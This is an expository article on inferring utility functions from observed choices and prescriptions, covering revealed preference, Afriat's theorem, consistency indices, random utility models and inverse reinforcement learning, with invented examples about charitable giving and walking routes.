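# Inferring a person's utility function from choices and measuring its distance from what they prescribe

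## What is compared when choices are set against prescriptions?

A utility function gives each option a number, higher for options a person ranks higher. Economists fit such functions to what people buy, save and give away. An observer can fit a second function to what the same person says ought to be done, then ask how far apart the two are and whether the person later moves in the direction they recommended. The methods come from economics and machine learning, where researchers infer goals from behaviour. Moral philosophy supplies an account of what people commit themselves to when they say "ought".

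An invented example illustrates most of the ideas. Mara has 100 a month to divide between herself and charity. She keeps 95 and gives 5, but says that anyone in her position ought to give 20. A year later she gives 8.

On the obvious reading, Mara began 15 short of her own standard and has since made up 3. That reading is nearly enough for one person, one cause and one fixed budget. But when the choices cover many goods at changing prices, or when the "ought" is about how much to care about something and specifies no sum of money, no single subtraction can measure the gap, and the observer needs to compare functions.

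### Preferences and the functions that represent them

Preferring one option to another means ranking it higher. We infer that Mara prefers the split 95/5 to the split 80/20 because she could have chosen either and took 95/5. A utility function represents her preferences if it gives one option a larger number than another exactly when she prefers the first. The numbers don't measure satisfaction or pleasure, which "utility" once meant and still means in some moral philosophy, so Mara may get no enjoyment from the 95 she keeps.

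Not every person has a utility function. With a finite list of options, a person is guaranteed to have one if she can compare any two options (completeness) and, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, also prefers A to C (transitivity). When amounts vary smoothly, as money roughly does, economists usually add continuity, which rules out rankings that flip at an arbitrarily small change. Continuity fails for someone who always wants more for herself and considers the charity's share only to break exact ties. Her ranking is complete and transitive, yet no utility function represents it.

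Mara's preferences are better behaved, or at least it does no harm to suppose so. Write x for what she keeps and y for what she gives, and let

u(x, y) = (1 − a) ln x + a ln y,

where ln is the natural logarithm and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on giving. One more unit kept adds about (1 − a)/x to the total, and one more unit given adds about a/y. At the best split the two are equal, because otherwise Mara could do better by moving a little money across. Setting (1 − a)/x equal to a/y, with x + y = 100, gives y = 100a. A person who maximises this function therefore gives away exactly the share a, and an observer can read a straight off the donation.

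| | Kept | Given | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Mara does at first | 95 | 5 | 0.05 |
| What she says anyone in her position ought to do | 80 | 20 | 0.20 |
| What she does a year later | 92 | 8 | 0.08 |

Mara's *revealed utility function* is the one that best explains her observed choices, given a model of how she chooses. We use the simplest possible model, in which she knows her options and picks the best. Under this model, her revealed function has a = 0.05 at the start and a = 0.08 a year later. Her *prescribed utility function* is the one that, if maximised, would produce what she says ought to be done, and it has a = 0.20. It expresses her prescriptions in the same form as her choices, without assuming that she has a second set of desires.

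The logarithm was chosen because it makes the arithmetic easy, and the formula implies more than Mara's behaviour supports. For instance, it implies that she would give 10 if she had 200 to divide, but nothing in her record shows whether she would. It is also unclear what the prescription requires at other incomes. "Anyone in my position ought to give 20" could mean 20 whatever the income, or it could mean a fifth of it, and the two are the same at an income of 100.

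### Why the two functions cannot simply be subtracted

Suppose Mara could only give 5, 20 or 50, and her revealed utility function ranks these options in that order, from best to worst. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent the ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. If only the order of the numbers matters, the utility function is *ordinal*, and any transformation that keeps the order represents the ranking equally well. An ordinal function doesn't measure how much better one option is than another.

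In a *cardinal* utility function, the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities also have meaning, usually defined through choices involving risk. Suppose Mara can either give 20 for certain or enter a lottery in which she gives 5 with probability p and 50 otherwise. If her cardinal utilities for giving 5, 20 and 50 are 3, 2 and 1, and she goes by the average utility weighted by probability, she prefers the lottery when p is above 1/2. If they are 100, 2 and 1, she prefers it when p is above 1/99. The two sets of numbers now predict different behaviour. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed in the 1940s that anyone whose choices among lotteries obey four conditions has a utility function of this kind. The conditions are completeness, transitivity, a form of continuity, and independence, which requires that mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries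 never reverses the preference between them.

If Mara's formula with a = 0.05 is treated as a cardinal function, it implies that she would take the lottery only when p exceeds about 0.81. But she has never faced such a lottery, so this threshold comes from the logarithm and is not evidence about her. Her monthly giving supports only an ordinal function.

Even a cardinal utility function has an arbitrary zero and unit, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do. Adding a constant to every value, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, changes no choice, whether or not the options include lotteries.

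This rules out the most natural way to measure Mara's gap, which is to subtract one function from the other. At the split she chooses, her revealed function has the value 4.41 and her prescribed function 3.96, a difference of 0.44 when calculated from the unrounded values. Adding 10 to the prescribed function everywhere changes the difference to −9.56, even though Mara hasn't changed and the function still ranks every split as before, with giving 20 at the top. Economists face the same difficulty when they try to compare the utilities of two people.

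A usable comparison has to use features that don't change under rescaling. These include the order of the options, the best split, and, once the observer has settled on the formula, the weight a. The alternative is to put both functions on a common scale by some convention and defend that convention.

### What kind of statement a prescription is

Mara's remark about giving 20 is a *prescription*: a statement of what ought to be done, by herself and by anyone in the same position. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993) discusses a similar case in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, a study of the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare. On Hare's view, someone who thinks that Fred ought to give money to Oxfam must also prescribe that she herself give if she were in exactly Fred's circumstances, with his desires and beliefs. A prescription for oneself likewise extends to others in the same circumstances. Coetzee (1992)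 explains in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism* that a moral reason cannot depend on a reference to a particular individual, so Mara may not exempt herself for being Mara. She may exempt herself because she has debts, but then she must exempt everyone with the same debts.

People say other things that sound much like prescriptions, and an observer who mixes them in will fit the wrong function.

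If Mara says "I expect I'll be giving 20 by next year" and then gives 8, her prediction was false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes Hare's distinction between telling someone *that* something is so and telling someone *to* do something. A statement of the first kind is at fault if it doesn't match the facts, but when a person doesn't do what they were told to do, the fault is in the action. Giving 8 therefore doesn't refute Mara's "ought", as it does her prediction.

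"I'd love to be more generous" is a wish rather than a prescription because it makes no demand. Mara can wish she gave 20 without thinking that she, or anyone, falls short by giving 5. The contrast between beliefs and desires does not capture this difference. Millar (2005), in *Making Moral Judgements*, reports the standard view that beliefs aim to fit the world while desires aim to get the world to fit them. Wishes are like desires in this respect, and on Hare's account so are prescriptions.

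An intention ("I'll give 20 from January") concerns Mara alone. She can drop it in February without contradicting anything she thinks about her neighbours.

Hare tied intentions to prescriptions more tightly than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that to assent sincerely to "I ought" is to have an overriding desire to act, and an intention to act wherever that seems feasible. Taken strictly, this means a sincere person with the power to act could have no gap between choices and prescriptions to measure, so Mara's 5 would show either that she does not fully mean her "ought" or that something prevents her from acting on it. Everyone's first objection to the theory, according to the entry, is that "I ought to" does not seem to entail "I will".

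Millar defends a looser test. Someone whose depression leaves her unmotivated to act can still sincerely judge that she ought to, as long as she holds herself and others accountable for doing so. A study of gaps between choices and prescriptions needs roughly this kind of test. Mara means her prescription if she disapproves of her own 5 and would disapprove of another person's 5 in the same position.

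### Ranking motives, and changing them

A prescribed utility function ranks splits of money, but people also rank motives. Mara's *evaluation function* ranks possible motives or utility functions, including her own, as better or worse to have. She might think a = 0.20 is a better weight to have than her own 0.05, and also better than 0.60, which would leave her unable to pay the rent.

The function at the top of this ranking need not be the prescribed one. Mara might believe that people usually fall a little short of whatever they care about, and conclude that the best motive to have is a = 0.25, because people who have it end up giving 20. Or she might set up a standing order for 20 and resent it every month. Her choices would then agree with her prescription, but she would still consider her motives poor. Hare was interested in this second kind of ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia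 of Philosophy, he replaced Aristotle's question of what sort of person to be with the question of what sort of person to bring up his children to be. A parent who asks that is comparing motives, and most of the choices those motives will lead to are years away.

The *prescribed change* is the difference between how a person now chooses or values and how they say they ought to. For Mara, it is from 5 to 20, or from a = 0.05 to a = 0.20. The *actual change* is the difference between her choices, or her revealed utility functions, at two dates. It is from 5 to 8, or from 0.05 to 0.08, so she moved a fifth of the way toward what she prescribed. The two donations cannot establish whether she moved because of her prescription.

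### Where the question comes from

Inferring preferences from choices goes back to the American economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to rebuild the theory of consumer demand on what can be observed. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. A consistent shopper would then never choose the second when the first is affordable.

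Mara breaks that rule. She gave 5 when she could have given 8, and later gave 8 when she could have given 5. Her choices are inconsistent if treated as one dataset, and no utility function with a single best split explains both. Treated as two datasets a year apart, they record a change of mind. Samuelson's method assumes that a person's ranking stays fixed while the observer collects the evidence, and critics have long objected that changing one's ranking is not irrational. Anyone asking whether people change as they say they should needs to explain that change, so it matters a great deal where the record is divided.

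In ethics, Hare (1952) thought that studying what a person does is the surest way to learn their moral principles. *The Language of Morals* held that a decision may involve both a principle, such as never to say what is false, and a view of what one would in fact be doing by taking each course. Hare allowed that the principle might, in theory, be missing. His account suggests that an observer who knows the decision and the person's view of the facts can try to work back to the principle. Without the view of the facts the inference fails, since a man who repeats a falsehood he believes has not abandoned a principle of honesty. Economists face the same problem when they infer utilities from choices without knowing what the chooser believed.

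Computer scientists took up the problem later, for a practical reason. Nobody can write down everything people want, so Stuart Russell and others have proposed that AI systems should learn it by watching what people do. One family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, infers from a sequence of actions the goals that would explain it. From Mara's first year of giving, such a system would infer a weight of 0.05, but she would say that nobody in her position ought to act on that weight.

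The definitions require an observer to start by recovering both functions, one from choices and one from prescriptions, and each recovery can go wrong in its own ways. The observer can then measure the distance between the functions on a scale that does not depend on an arbitrary zero or unit. With data from a second date, the observer can also compare the actual change with the prescribed one. Interpretation comes last, because a gap of 15 could come from weakness of will, an "ought" that Mara never quite meant, or a badly chosen formula.

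## How is a utility function built from a list of choices?

An observer could infer Mara's weight from a single donation only because we had already chosen the formula. Without a formula, the observer has to work out whether any utility function could have produced her choices, and then how much those choices narrow down the possible functions. Economists have known since the 1960s how to check whether some function fits, at least for people spending a budget. Narrowing down the possible functions is harder, and researchers are still publishing papers on it.

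### From purchases to a ranking

Suppose a shopper spends 10 a week on coffee and tea while the prices change. We write bundles and prices in the order (coffee, tea), so the bundle (4, 3) is four coffees and three teas. By Samuelson's reasoning, if she buys bundle A when she could have afforded B, then A is *directly revealed preferred* to B. If B would have cost less than she spent, the preference is *strict*. She could have bought B and a little more coffee, and economists assume that more is better, so B can't have been as good as A.

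An observer can also infer rankings from chains of choices. If she chose A over B in one week and B over C in another, then A is *indirectly revealed preferred* to C, even if she never had to choose between A and C directly.

The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out chains that form a loop. *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) states that if A is indirectly revealed preferred to B, then A must not lie strictly inside the budget when the person chooses B.

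Mara's gifts of 5 and 8 broke Samuelson's rule, but they satisfy GARP because of the word "strictly". Both splits cost exactly 100, so each is revealed preferred to the other, but neither is strictly revealed preferred. Someone indifferent between giving 5 and giving 8 could have done both, so an observer relying on GARP alone would miss Mara's change of mind.

### Afriat's theorem

A finite list of purchases fits some continuous, increasing utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP. A function "fits" if, at each set of observed prices, nothing the person could afford has a higher utility than what she bought. The economist Sydney Afriat proved this result in 1967, and the version given here is from *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024).

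The theorem comes with a recipe for building the function. For each choice i, look for a number Uᵢ, which will be the utility of the bundle she bought, and a positive number λᵢ, which is roughly what one more unit of money was worth to her at that moment. For every pair of choices i and j, the numbers must satisfy

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of bundle j at the prices of choice i − amount spent in choice i).

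These are *Afriat's inequalities*. If bundle j cost more than the bundle she bought in week i, it may be better, but by no more than the value of the extra money. If it cost less, it must be worse by at least the value of the money she would have saved.

Once the numbers are in hand, the utility of any bundle z, whether or not she ever bought it, is the smallest value over all the choices i of

Uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of z at the prices of choice i − amount spent in choice i).

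For any bundle she could afford in week i, the bracket is zero or negative, so the bundle's utility is at most Uᵢ. The inequalities guarantee that the bundle she bought has utility exactly Uᵢ, so no bundle she could afford that week has higher utility.

Suppose she buys (4, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 4) at prices (2, 1). Each purchase costs 10, and each time the other bundle would have cost 11. She could never afford the bundle she didn't buy, so neither is revealed preferred to the other and GARP holds. Both brackets equal 1, and the inequalities reduce to U₂ ≤ U₁ + λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ + λ₂. Setting both utilities to 10 and both λs to 1 satisfies them, and the recipe gives

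u(x, y) = min(x + 2y, 2x + y).

At prices (1, 2) she can't afford anything with x + 2y above 10, so nothing she can afford has a higher utility than (4, 3), whose utility is 10. The same argument works for (3, 4) at prices (2, 1).

Under this function, both purchases are optimal, but so are other bundles she could have bought. At prices (1, 2), every bundle on her budget line with at least 3⅓ coffees has a utility of 10, including ten coffees and no tea. Other functions also fit her choices. Raising U₂ to 10.5 gives min(x + 2y, 2x + y + 0.5), which fits just as well but ranks (3, 4) above (4, 3). Raising U₁ instead reverses that ranking. So although her two purchases are consistent, the observer can't tell which of the two bundles she likes better.

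### When no function fits

Now suppose she buys (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1), each time buying more of the more expensive good. She spends 10 each time, but the other bundle would have cost only 8, so each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other. Afriat's inequalities become U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

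People make mistakes, so the observer will usually want to know how bad a conflict is. To compute Afriat's *efficiency index* (often called the critical cost efficiency index), the observer shrinks every budget by the same proportion and counts a bundle as rejected only if the shrunken budget would have covered it. The index is the largest share of the budgets at which no conflict remains. Here it is 0.8, because any budget above 8 would more than cover each rejected bundle. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* that a score of 0.95 means some utility function ranks each chosen bundle above everything more than 5% cheaper. At 0.8 the margin is 20%.

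The *money pump index* measures how much a trader could make from the same conflict. At prices (1, 2), the trader sells her (2, 4) for 10 and buys (4, 2) for 8. When prices change to (2, 1), the trader sells her (4, 2) for 10 and buys (2, 4) for 8. The trader now holds no coffee or tea and has made 4, which is 20% of the 20 she spent.

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, use this example at half the scale. They prove that the most a trader could extract from a person's whole record of choices equals the least she can have overpaid for the total utility she got, across all well-behaved utility functions, so the same number measures both exploitability and wasted money. Their trader can also profit from some records that satisfy GARP, so having no money pump is a stricter standard than GARP.

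In 1985, the economists Houtman and Maks ignored money and looked for the largest set of choices that are consistent with one another. In this example, that set contains one of the two choices. The *minimum cost index* is again based on money. It is the lowest cost of deleting enough revealed preferences to break every loop. Here, deleting one of the two revealed preferences costs 2 out of 20.

The table also includes a much milder conflict. She buys (3.2, 3.4) at prices (1, 2) and (3.4, 3.2) at prices (2, 1). In each case, the bundle she rejected would have cost 9.8.

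| Index | Score for perfect consistency | Rejected bundles cost 8 | Rejected bundles cost 9.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat's efficiency index | 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Money pump index | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Minimum cost index | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Houtman and Maks, as a share of choices | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Houtman and Maks score is the same for both conflicts because it counts choices and ignores the size of a mistake. Afriat's index instead depends on the worst conflict in the record, so one bad mistake among 25 choices can lower it to 0.8 while the Houtman and Maks score stays at 0.96. Hal Varian's refinement gives every purchase its own efficiency, so one mistake no longer shrinks all the other budgets.

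No index can have every property an observer would like. Chen, Lanier and Quah show this with someone who buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), spending 12 each time. When she bought (4, 4), the bundle (2, 5) would have cost only 9. When she bought (2, 5), the bundle (4, 4) would have cost exactly 12. This violates GARP, but shifting her first purchase even slightly toward the second good removes the violation. An index that changes smoothly with the data, such as Afriat's, therefore has to give this record a perfect score, although no well-behaved utility function fits it. An index that gives perfect scores only to records that pass GARP, such as Houtman and Maks's, must jump when her purchase shifts by that small amount. Chen, Lanier and Quah find no principled way to choose between the two.

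### Why some tests are easy to pass

A perfect score means little if the person could not have failed with the budgets she faced. If her income changes but prices don't, for example, her budget lines are parallel. What she buys when rich may then be revealed preferred to what she buys when poor, but never the other way round, because she couldn't have afforded the first bundle when she was poor, so she will satisfy GARP whatever she buys.

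Even when budgets cross, the test may detect few inconsistencies. In the coffee and tea example, her choices conflict only if each falls on the third of its budget line that lies inside the other budget. Someone who picked a point on each line at random would fail the test one time in nine. Economists call this failure rate among random choosers the test's *power*, following a proposal by Bronars in 1987. Using more budgets that cross in more places raises the power.

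Random choice is a crude alternative to test against, though, since hardly anyone buys at random. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, start from how large a departure from utility maximisation the observer wants to detect. If a person's purchases change smoothly with prices, and the observer samples prices at random, then any description of their purchases that fits enough observations must also be close to their real behaviour at unsampled prices. The paper derives how many observations are enough to reject consistency, with a chosen probability, for anyone further than a chosen distance from it. In its simulations with four goods, detecting small departures from general utility maximisation took large samples, while modest samples were enough to detect small departures from expected utility. The paper presents these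 results as showing what is possible in principle, because an observer would need to know in advance how sharply purchases can respond to prices.

### Preferences for giving

Andreoni and Miller applied this method to generosity by varying the price of giving. They had 176 volunteers from economics courses divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous other person. In one decision, a subject had 40 tokens worth 3 points each if kept and 1 point each if passed on, so giving the other person a point cost 3 points. In another, tokens were worth 1 point if kept and 3 if passed on, so giving a point cost a third of a point. Most subjects made eight such decisions, and the last group made eleven. The experimenters then picked one decision at random and paid it out at 10 cents a point.

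Subjects passed more tokens when each point they gave up brought the other person more points. On average they passed 8 of the 40 tokens when it brought fewer points and 12.8 when it brought more, so the other person received 8 points in the first case and about 38 in the second. When each point given up brought the other person exactly one point, subjects gave away 23% of their tokens.

Eighteen of the 176 people violated GARP. For fourteen of them, a tiny change in one choice would have removed the violation, so Afriat's index still gave them a perfect 1. The other four scored below 1, three of them below 0.95, the threshold Varian had suggested. These results show the trade-off between smooth and exact indices in real data, since an exact index counts 18 people as inconsistent and Afriat's counts 4. Both counts are small compared with what random choice would produce. Among 50,000 simulated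 random choosers, 78.1% violated the axioms on the eight budgets and 94.7% on the eleven.

The choices also revealed different kinds of altruism. Forty subjects kept everything, as if maximising their own payoff. Twenty-five always equalised the two payoffs, as if maximising the smaller one. Eleven gave every token to whoever would get more points for it, as if maximising the total. These three functions fit 43% of the subjects exactly, and Andreoni and Miller sorted everyone else by the function they came closest to. Counting both groups, the selfish function was the best fit for 47% of subjects, the equalising function for 30% and the total-maximising function for 22%.

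To tell some utility functions apart, an observer has to vary how much a passed token is worth. Suppose someone splits 40 tokens evenly when each token is worth 1 point to whoever holds it. She may want both people to get the same number of points, she may care only about the total, or she may follow Mara's formula with a = 0.5. If each token she passes is instead worth 3 points, while those she keeps are still worth 1, she will pass 10 tokens in the first case, all 40 in the second, and 20 in the third. Mara's own choices were all recorded at a single exchange rate.

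The last group also made a choice in which the experimenters fixed the division of tokens, for instance 10 to the subject and 130 to the other person, and the subject set the value of a token anywhere from 0 to 10 cents. Anyone for whom more is always better would choose 10 cents. But 23% of subjects showed that they did not always prefer more, as when a person gives up some of her own money to reduce the other person's larger share. Afriat's theorem assumes that no one has such preferences. The ordinary budgets could not have revealed them because subjects had to allocate every token.

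### Choices under risk

The same method works when the two goods are payoffs in two possible outcomes. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest early study of this kind, with 1,182 members of a Dutch household panel. Each person divided tokens between a blue account and a red one 25 times, knowing that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely to be chosen. A computer drew the budget lines at random. Each line crossed at least one axis at 50 tokens or more and neither above 100, so the lines varied in slope and height.

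Consistency varied a great deal. People with higher incomes and more education scored higher, as did men and younger people. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth. Choi and colleagues report in the working paper that this association changed little when they controlled for current and past income, education, family structure, risk tolerance and personality test results. They treat consistency as a measure of how well people decide, which is reasonable, but the correlation can't show that deciding better made anyone richer.

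Someone can also get a perfect score while making choices that few people would defend. Suppose she faces prices (1, 2) and puts 2 in the first account and 4 in the second. She pays 10 for an equal chance of getting 2 or 4. Reversing the amounts would have given her the same chances for 8. Yet a single choice can't violate GARP, and someone who makes this mistake repeatedly may still pass if she makes it consistently. GARP allows utility functions in which the two accounts are different goods, like coffee and tea, even though they differ only in colour.

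Expected utility doesn't allow this if each extra unit of money is worth less to her than the one before. It values a split at ½u(x) + ½u(y), with the same function u for both accounts, so she should put less in the more expensive one. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) measures how far a record of choices is from fitting such a function. The measure, e, is the smallest number for which the choices would maximise expected utility if, in each decision, the person misjudged the odds between the accounts by a factor of at most 1 + e. A perfect fit gives e = 0. The choice of (2, 4) above gives e = 1, because she has to act as if the more expensive account were twice as likely to pay as the cheaper one. The paper proves that e is the same if the person instead misreads relative prices or distorts utilities by up to the same factor.

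They applied the measure to the Dutch panel and two American ones, 3,719 people in all after leaving out the five who fitted expected utility exactly. The median e in the Dutch panel was about 2.7, so a typical member had to misjudge the odds by a factor of 3.7 in at least one decision. Among people with a perfect efficiency index, e varied as widely as in the whole sample, and a substantial number of them had made at least one choice like (2, 4). The two measures were only weakly related, with rank correlations between −0.11 and −0.35. (They are negative because a high efficiency index and a low e both indicate consistency.)

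This doesn't refute expected utility. The measure assumes that people are averse to risk, and it depends on a person's worst decisions, although dropping one or two of them didn't change the general pattern. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for people misperceiving prices, they could reject expected utility for at most 30% of the Dutch panel and 11% and 21% of the two American panels. Still, consistency with some utility function is a low standard when the choices involve risk.

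Consistency in one setting may not carry over to another either. Chen, Liu and colleagues invited 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain to make 22 two-account decisions, and compared the consistency of these decisions with that of their meat and vegetable purchases over two years. The two sets of scores were uncorrelated on all four indices in the table above. In another group of 302 customers, consistency scores for decisions about risk, giving and food correlated moderately when all the decisions were made in the experiment. Consistent investing is therefore little evidence of consistent shopping, and it may not indicate how consistently someone gives to charity outside a laboratory.

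### What a finite record can recover

More data narrow down the candidates, but an observer can collect choices for a long time and still end up with the wrong function. One reason is the arbitrary unit from the previous section. Dividing Mara's utility function by 2, 3, 4 and so on gives a sequence of functions that all rank her options correctly, but the sequence approaches a flat function, under which she is indifferent between all of them.

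*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that choices may not reveal a person's utility function even when her ranking has only one of the right type, although decision theorists often argue that they will. Functions that fit longer and longer lists of choices can converge to one that did not generate them. The inference works if everyone agrees that certain changes to an option are improvements. For example, when the options are sums of money that depend on what happens, a person should prefer an option that pays more whatever happens. With that assumption, an observer can recover her ranking from enough choices between pairs, and then a utility function of a standard type, including her beliefs and her attitude to risk. This works even if she makes mistakes, as long as she picks the option she prefers more often than not.

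Chen, Lanier and Quah show that when the record contains a conflict, there may be no function with the smallest misfit. For the person who bought (4, 4) and (2, 5), every well-behaved function implies that she wasted some money, but for each one there is another that implies she wasted less. Most of the standard measures of misfit have this problem, including Afriat's and Varian's. Minimising the Houtman and Maks count does produce a best function. So does restricting the search to a narrower class, such as functions under which a person's spending shares don't depend on her income. Mara's formula belongs to that class. This is a practical reason to choose a formula, but it isn't evidence that the formula is true.

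The paper gives a more cautious way to draw conclusions from choices that conflict. One bundle is *robustly preferred* to another if there is some level of fit such that every well-behaved utility function fitting at least that well ranks the first bundle at least as high as the second. The observer can then make some comparisons with confidence and leave the others open. The paper applies this method to American households' supermarket purchases to estimate how much more of other drinks a household would need to make up for a 25% cut in soda. The Afriat, Varian, and Houtman-Maks measures gave broadly similar amounts, and Varian's gave the tightest bounds.

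An observer who has a model of how a person makes mistakes could recover what she wants even from choices that are repeatedly wrong. Lanier and colleagues consider a shopper who chooses optimally for the wrong prices, for instance because she remembers last month's. If the prices she has in mind vary in the same way as the real ones, and each unit of money she spends has a fixed value in her utility, then the utility function that implies the least waste approaches her true one as the record of her choices grows.

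## How is it estimated when behaviour is noisy or unfolds in steps?

The consistency tests treat every choice as a true expression of preference and measure how much the choices conflict. But people often choose differently when they face the same options twice, usually without seeming to have changed their minds. An observer can instead include errors in the choice model and look for the utility function that best explains all the choices.

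### The logit rule

In a *random utility model*, an option's utility at the moment of choice is the sum of a fixed part, u, and a random part that varies between occasions. The person picks the option with the highest total. The random part may represent misperception or passing moods, or differences between people if the observer has pooled their choices.

The assumed shape of the noise determines the formula. As Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, explain, ordinary bell-shaped noise gives the probit model, while noise with a slightly lopsided shape called the Gumbel distribution gives the logit model. The logit rule is

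P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(uA − uB))),

where b measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If b is 0 she might as well toss a coin, and if b is very large she almost never errs.

The observer can estimate utilities from choices by inverting the rule, which gives b(uA − uB) = ln(P/(1 − P)). If someone chooses A 73% of the time, this is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If they choose it 88% of the time, it is about 2. The choices determine only the product of b and the utility difference, so a careful person who slightly prefers A can choose it just as often as a careless person who strongly prefers it.

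The observer can also test the rule. If she picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each utility difference is 1, so the difference between A and C is 2 and she should pick A over C 88% of the time. The fitted function is therefore cardinal, like the one von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from lotteries, but the sizes of its gaps are inferred from how often she errs.

One of the two common ways to fit such a model is *maximum likelihood*, which finds the utilities that would have made the recorded choices most probable. If she chose A 73 times out of 100, the probability of that record is proportional to P⁷³(1 − P)²⁷, which is highest at P = 0.73. With many options, or a formula like Mara's, a computer adjusts all the unknown numbers together.

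Maximum likelihood fails when there are too few choices to fit. If she chose A ten times out of ten, the likelihood keeps rising as the difference in utility grows, so the estimated difference is infinite. *Bayesian* fitting avoids this by starting from a prior, which is a measure of how plausible each utility function is before the observer sees any choices. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1 gives the posterior. A prior that makes very large differences unlikely keeps the estimate finite, and the spread of the posterior shows how unsure the observer should be. Benavoli and Azzimonti put the prior on whole functions, so the observer has to assume something about how smoothly utility varies but doesn't have to choose a formula.

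### What response times add

Someone may usually pick x over y and still prefer y, depending on the shape of the noise. Suppose x seems better to her by 1 on six occasions out of ten, and y seems better by 2 on the other four. She picks x 60% of the time, yet y is ahead by 0.2 on average. Choices alone can't rule this out, because nobody can observe the noise directly.

In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) show that the time she takes to choose can rule it out. They rely on psychologists' repeated finding that people decide faster when the options are further apart in utility. In the example, she would decide faster when she chooses y, because y is far ahead whenever it is ahead at all.

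Their test amounts to counting the choices she made within a time limit. If, for every time limit, she chose x at least as often as y, then x is at least as good as y, whatever the shape of the noise. In the example, the fastest choices are all of y, so the observer draws no conclusion. If the data did come from a logit model, the test recovers every preference correctly, so the observer loses none of the ranking by not assuming logit.

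An observer can also use response times to rank two options that a person never had to choose between. If she picks z over x slowly and z over y quickly, x must be closer to z in utility, so she prefers x to y. This inference requires symmetric noise. It also requires the observer to compare specific percentiles of her response times rather than averages or medians. If she picks z with probability p, the observer uses the (1 − p)/p percentile of her response times for choosing z, which is the 25th percentile when p is 80% and about the 67th when p is 60%. If the noise also has the same shape for every pair of options, the observer can work out how often she would choose x over y.

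These theorems hold only if speed is linked to utility, and that link seems at real risk of failing for moral choices. Mara might hesitate over a donation because she feels guilty about the amount, even if she was never close to giving more.

### Choices that lead to other choices

People do many things mainly because of where they lead. To interpret such actions, the observer needs a model of how people plan.

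The standard model of behaviour that unfolds in steps is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the person is in some *state*, such as standing at a particular corner, and takes an *action*, such as turning left. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A *reward function* r assigns a number to each combination of state and action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards usually count for less, so each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* β between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its full value.

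The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (the expected value of the next state).

A person who plans perfectly takes the action with the highest Q. To model someone who plans imperfectly, we can replace u with Q in the logit rule.

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function a person was maximising, given the person's behaviour and how actions lead to states. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount that Ng and Russell wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to give a machine a goal to pursue. Ng and Russell also saw that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. They suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a clear margin.

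That approach works better for flawless demonstrations than for real people. Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that real behaviour is noisy and sometimes mistaken, and that the observer's description of the situation always omits something the person cared about. Later methods search for a reward function that makes the observed behaviour probable.

### The long way home

Omar can walk home from work by a direct route that takes 10 minutes or by one that goes past a friend's house and takes 14. Over 100 evenings, he takes the longer route 73 times.

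To explain this, we need to know how much he dislikes walking. Suppose that on another errand, one that doesn't involve the friend, he chooses between two routes and takes the one that is four minutes shorter 73% of the time. If we set b to 1, which fixes the unit, the logit rule implies that four minutes of walking lower his utility by 1, so each minute lowers it by 0.25. We ignore discounting because the walk is short. Let f be the reward for passing the friend's house. The direct route then has a utility of −2.5 and the longer one f − 3.5.

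*Bayesian IRL*, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, treats f as an unknown with a prior. Suppose the observer considers only f = 0, 1 and 2, and thinks them equally likely. Under these values, Omar would take the longer route on 27%, 50% and 73% of evenings, respectively. If he takes it on seven of the first ten, the posterior probabilities are about 1%, 31% and 68%. The observer can then nearly rule out that Omar doesn't care about passing the house, but is still quite unsure how much he cares.

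Larger problems have too many candidate reward functions to list. The algorithm makes a small random change to its current reward function, computes the resulting behaviour, and is more likely to keep the change if the new function has a higher posterior probability. Over a long run, its successive reward functions form a sample from the posterior.

*Maximum-entropy IRL*, which Ziebart and colleagues developed between 2008 and 2010, starts from averages, which in Omar's case are how many minutes he walks and how often he passes the house. Many policies would reproduce these averages. The method picks the most random of them, meaning the one with the highest entropy, to avoid assuming any pattern that isn't needed to match them. That policy follows the logit rule, and its reward weights are the same as those from maximum likelihood.

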